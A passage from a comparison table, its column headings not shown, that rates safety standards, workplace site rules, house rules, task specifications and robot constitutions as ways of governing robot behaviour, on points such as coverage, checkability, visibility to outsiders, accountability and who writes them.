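| Robot safety standards | Yes for the robot's body, rarely for its tasks | Yes for force and distance | Hardly, few visitors know them | Partly, they can support legal compliance | Partly, the manufacturer still defines the intended use |
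| Workplace site rules | Yes for routes, speeds and restricted areas | Yes, if the wording is exact | Yes, through training, signs and markings | Yes, the employer is accountable | Yes, the employer writes most of them |
| House rules | Partly, many are unwritten | Rarely, residents disagree and rules change | Residents may know them, but guests often don't | Weakly, and owners can't waive other people's rights | Yes, but their author may be the person at risk |
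| Task specifications | Yes, for one task at a time | Yes, if the robot's sensors supply the facts | No, outsiders rarely see them | Partly, logs can show which condition failed | Only if outsiders write or review them |
| Robot constitutions | Partly, terms such as "with care" stay open | Partly, the verdict depends on the model | Yes, if they are short and widely shared | Weakly, they have no legal force of their own | Rarely, companies or their models write most of them |
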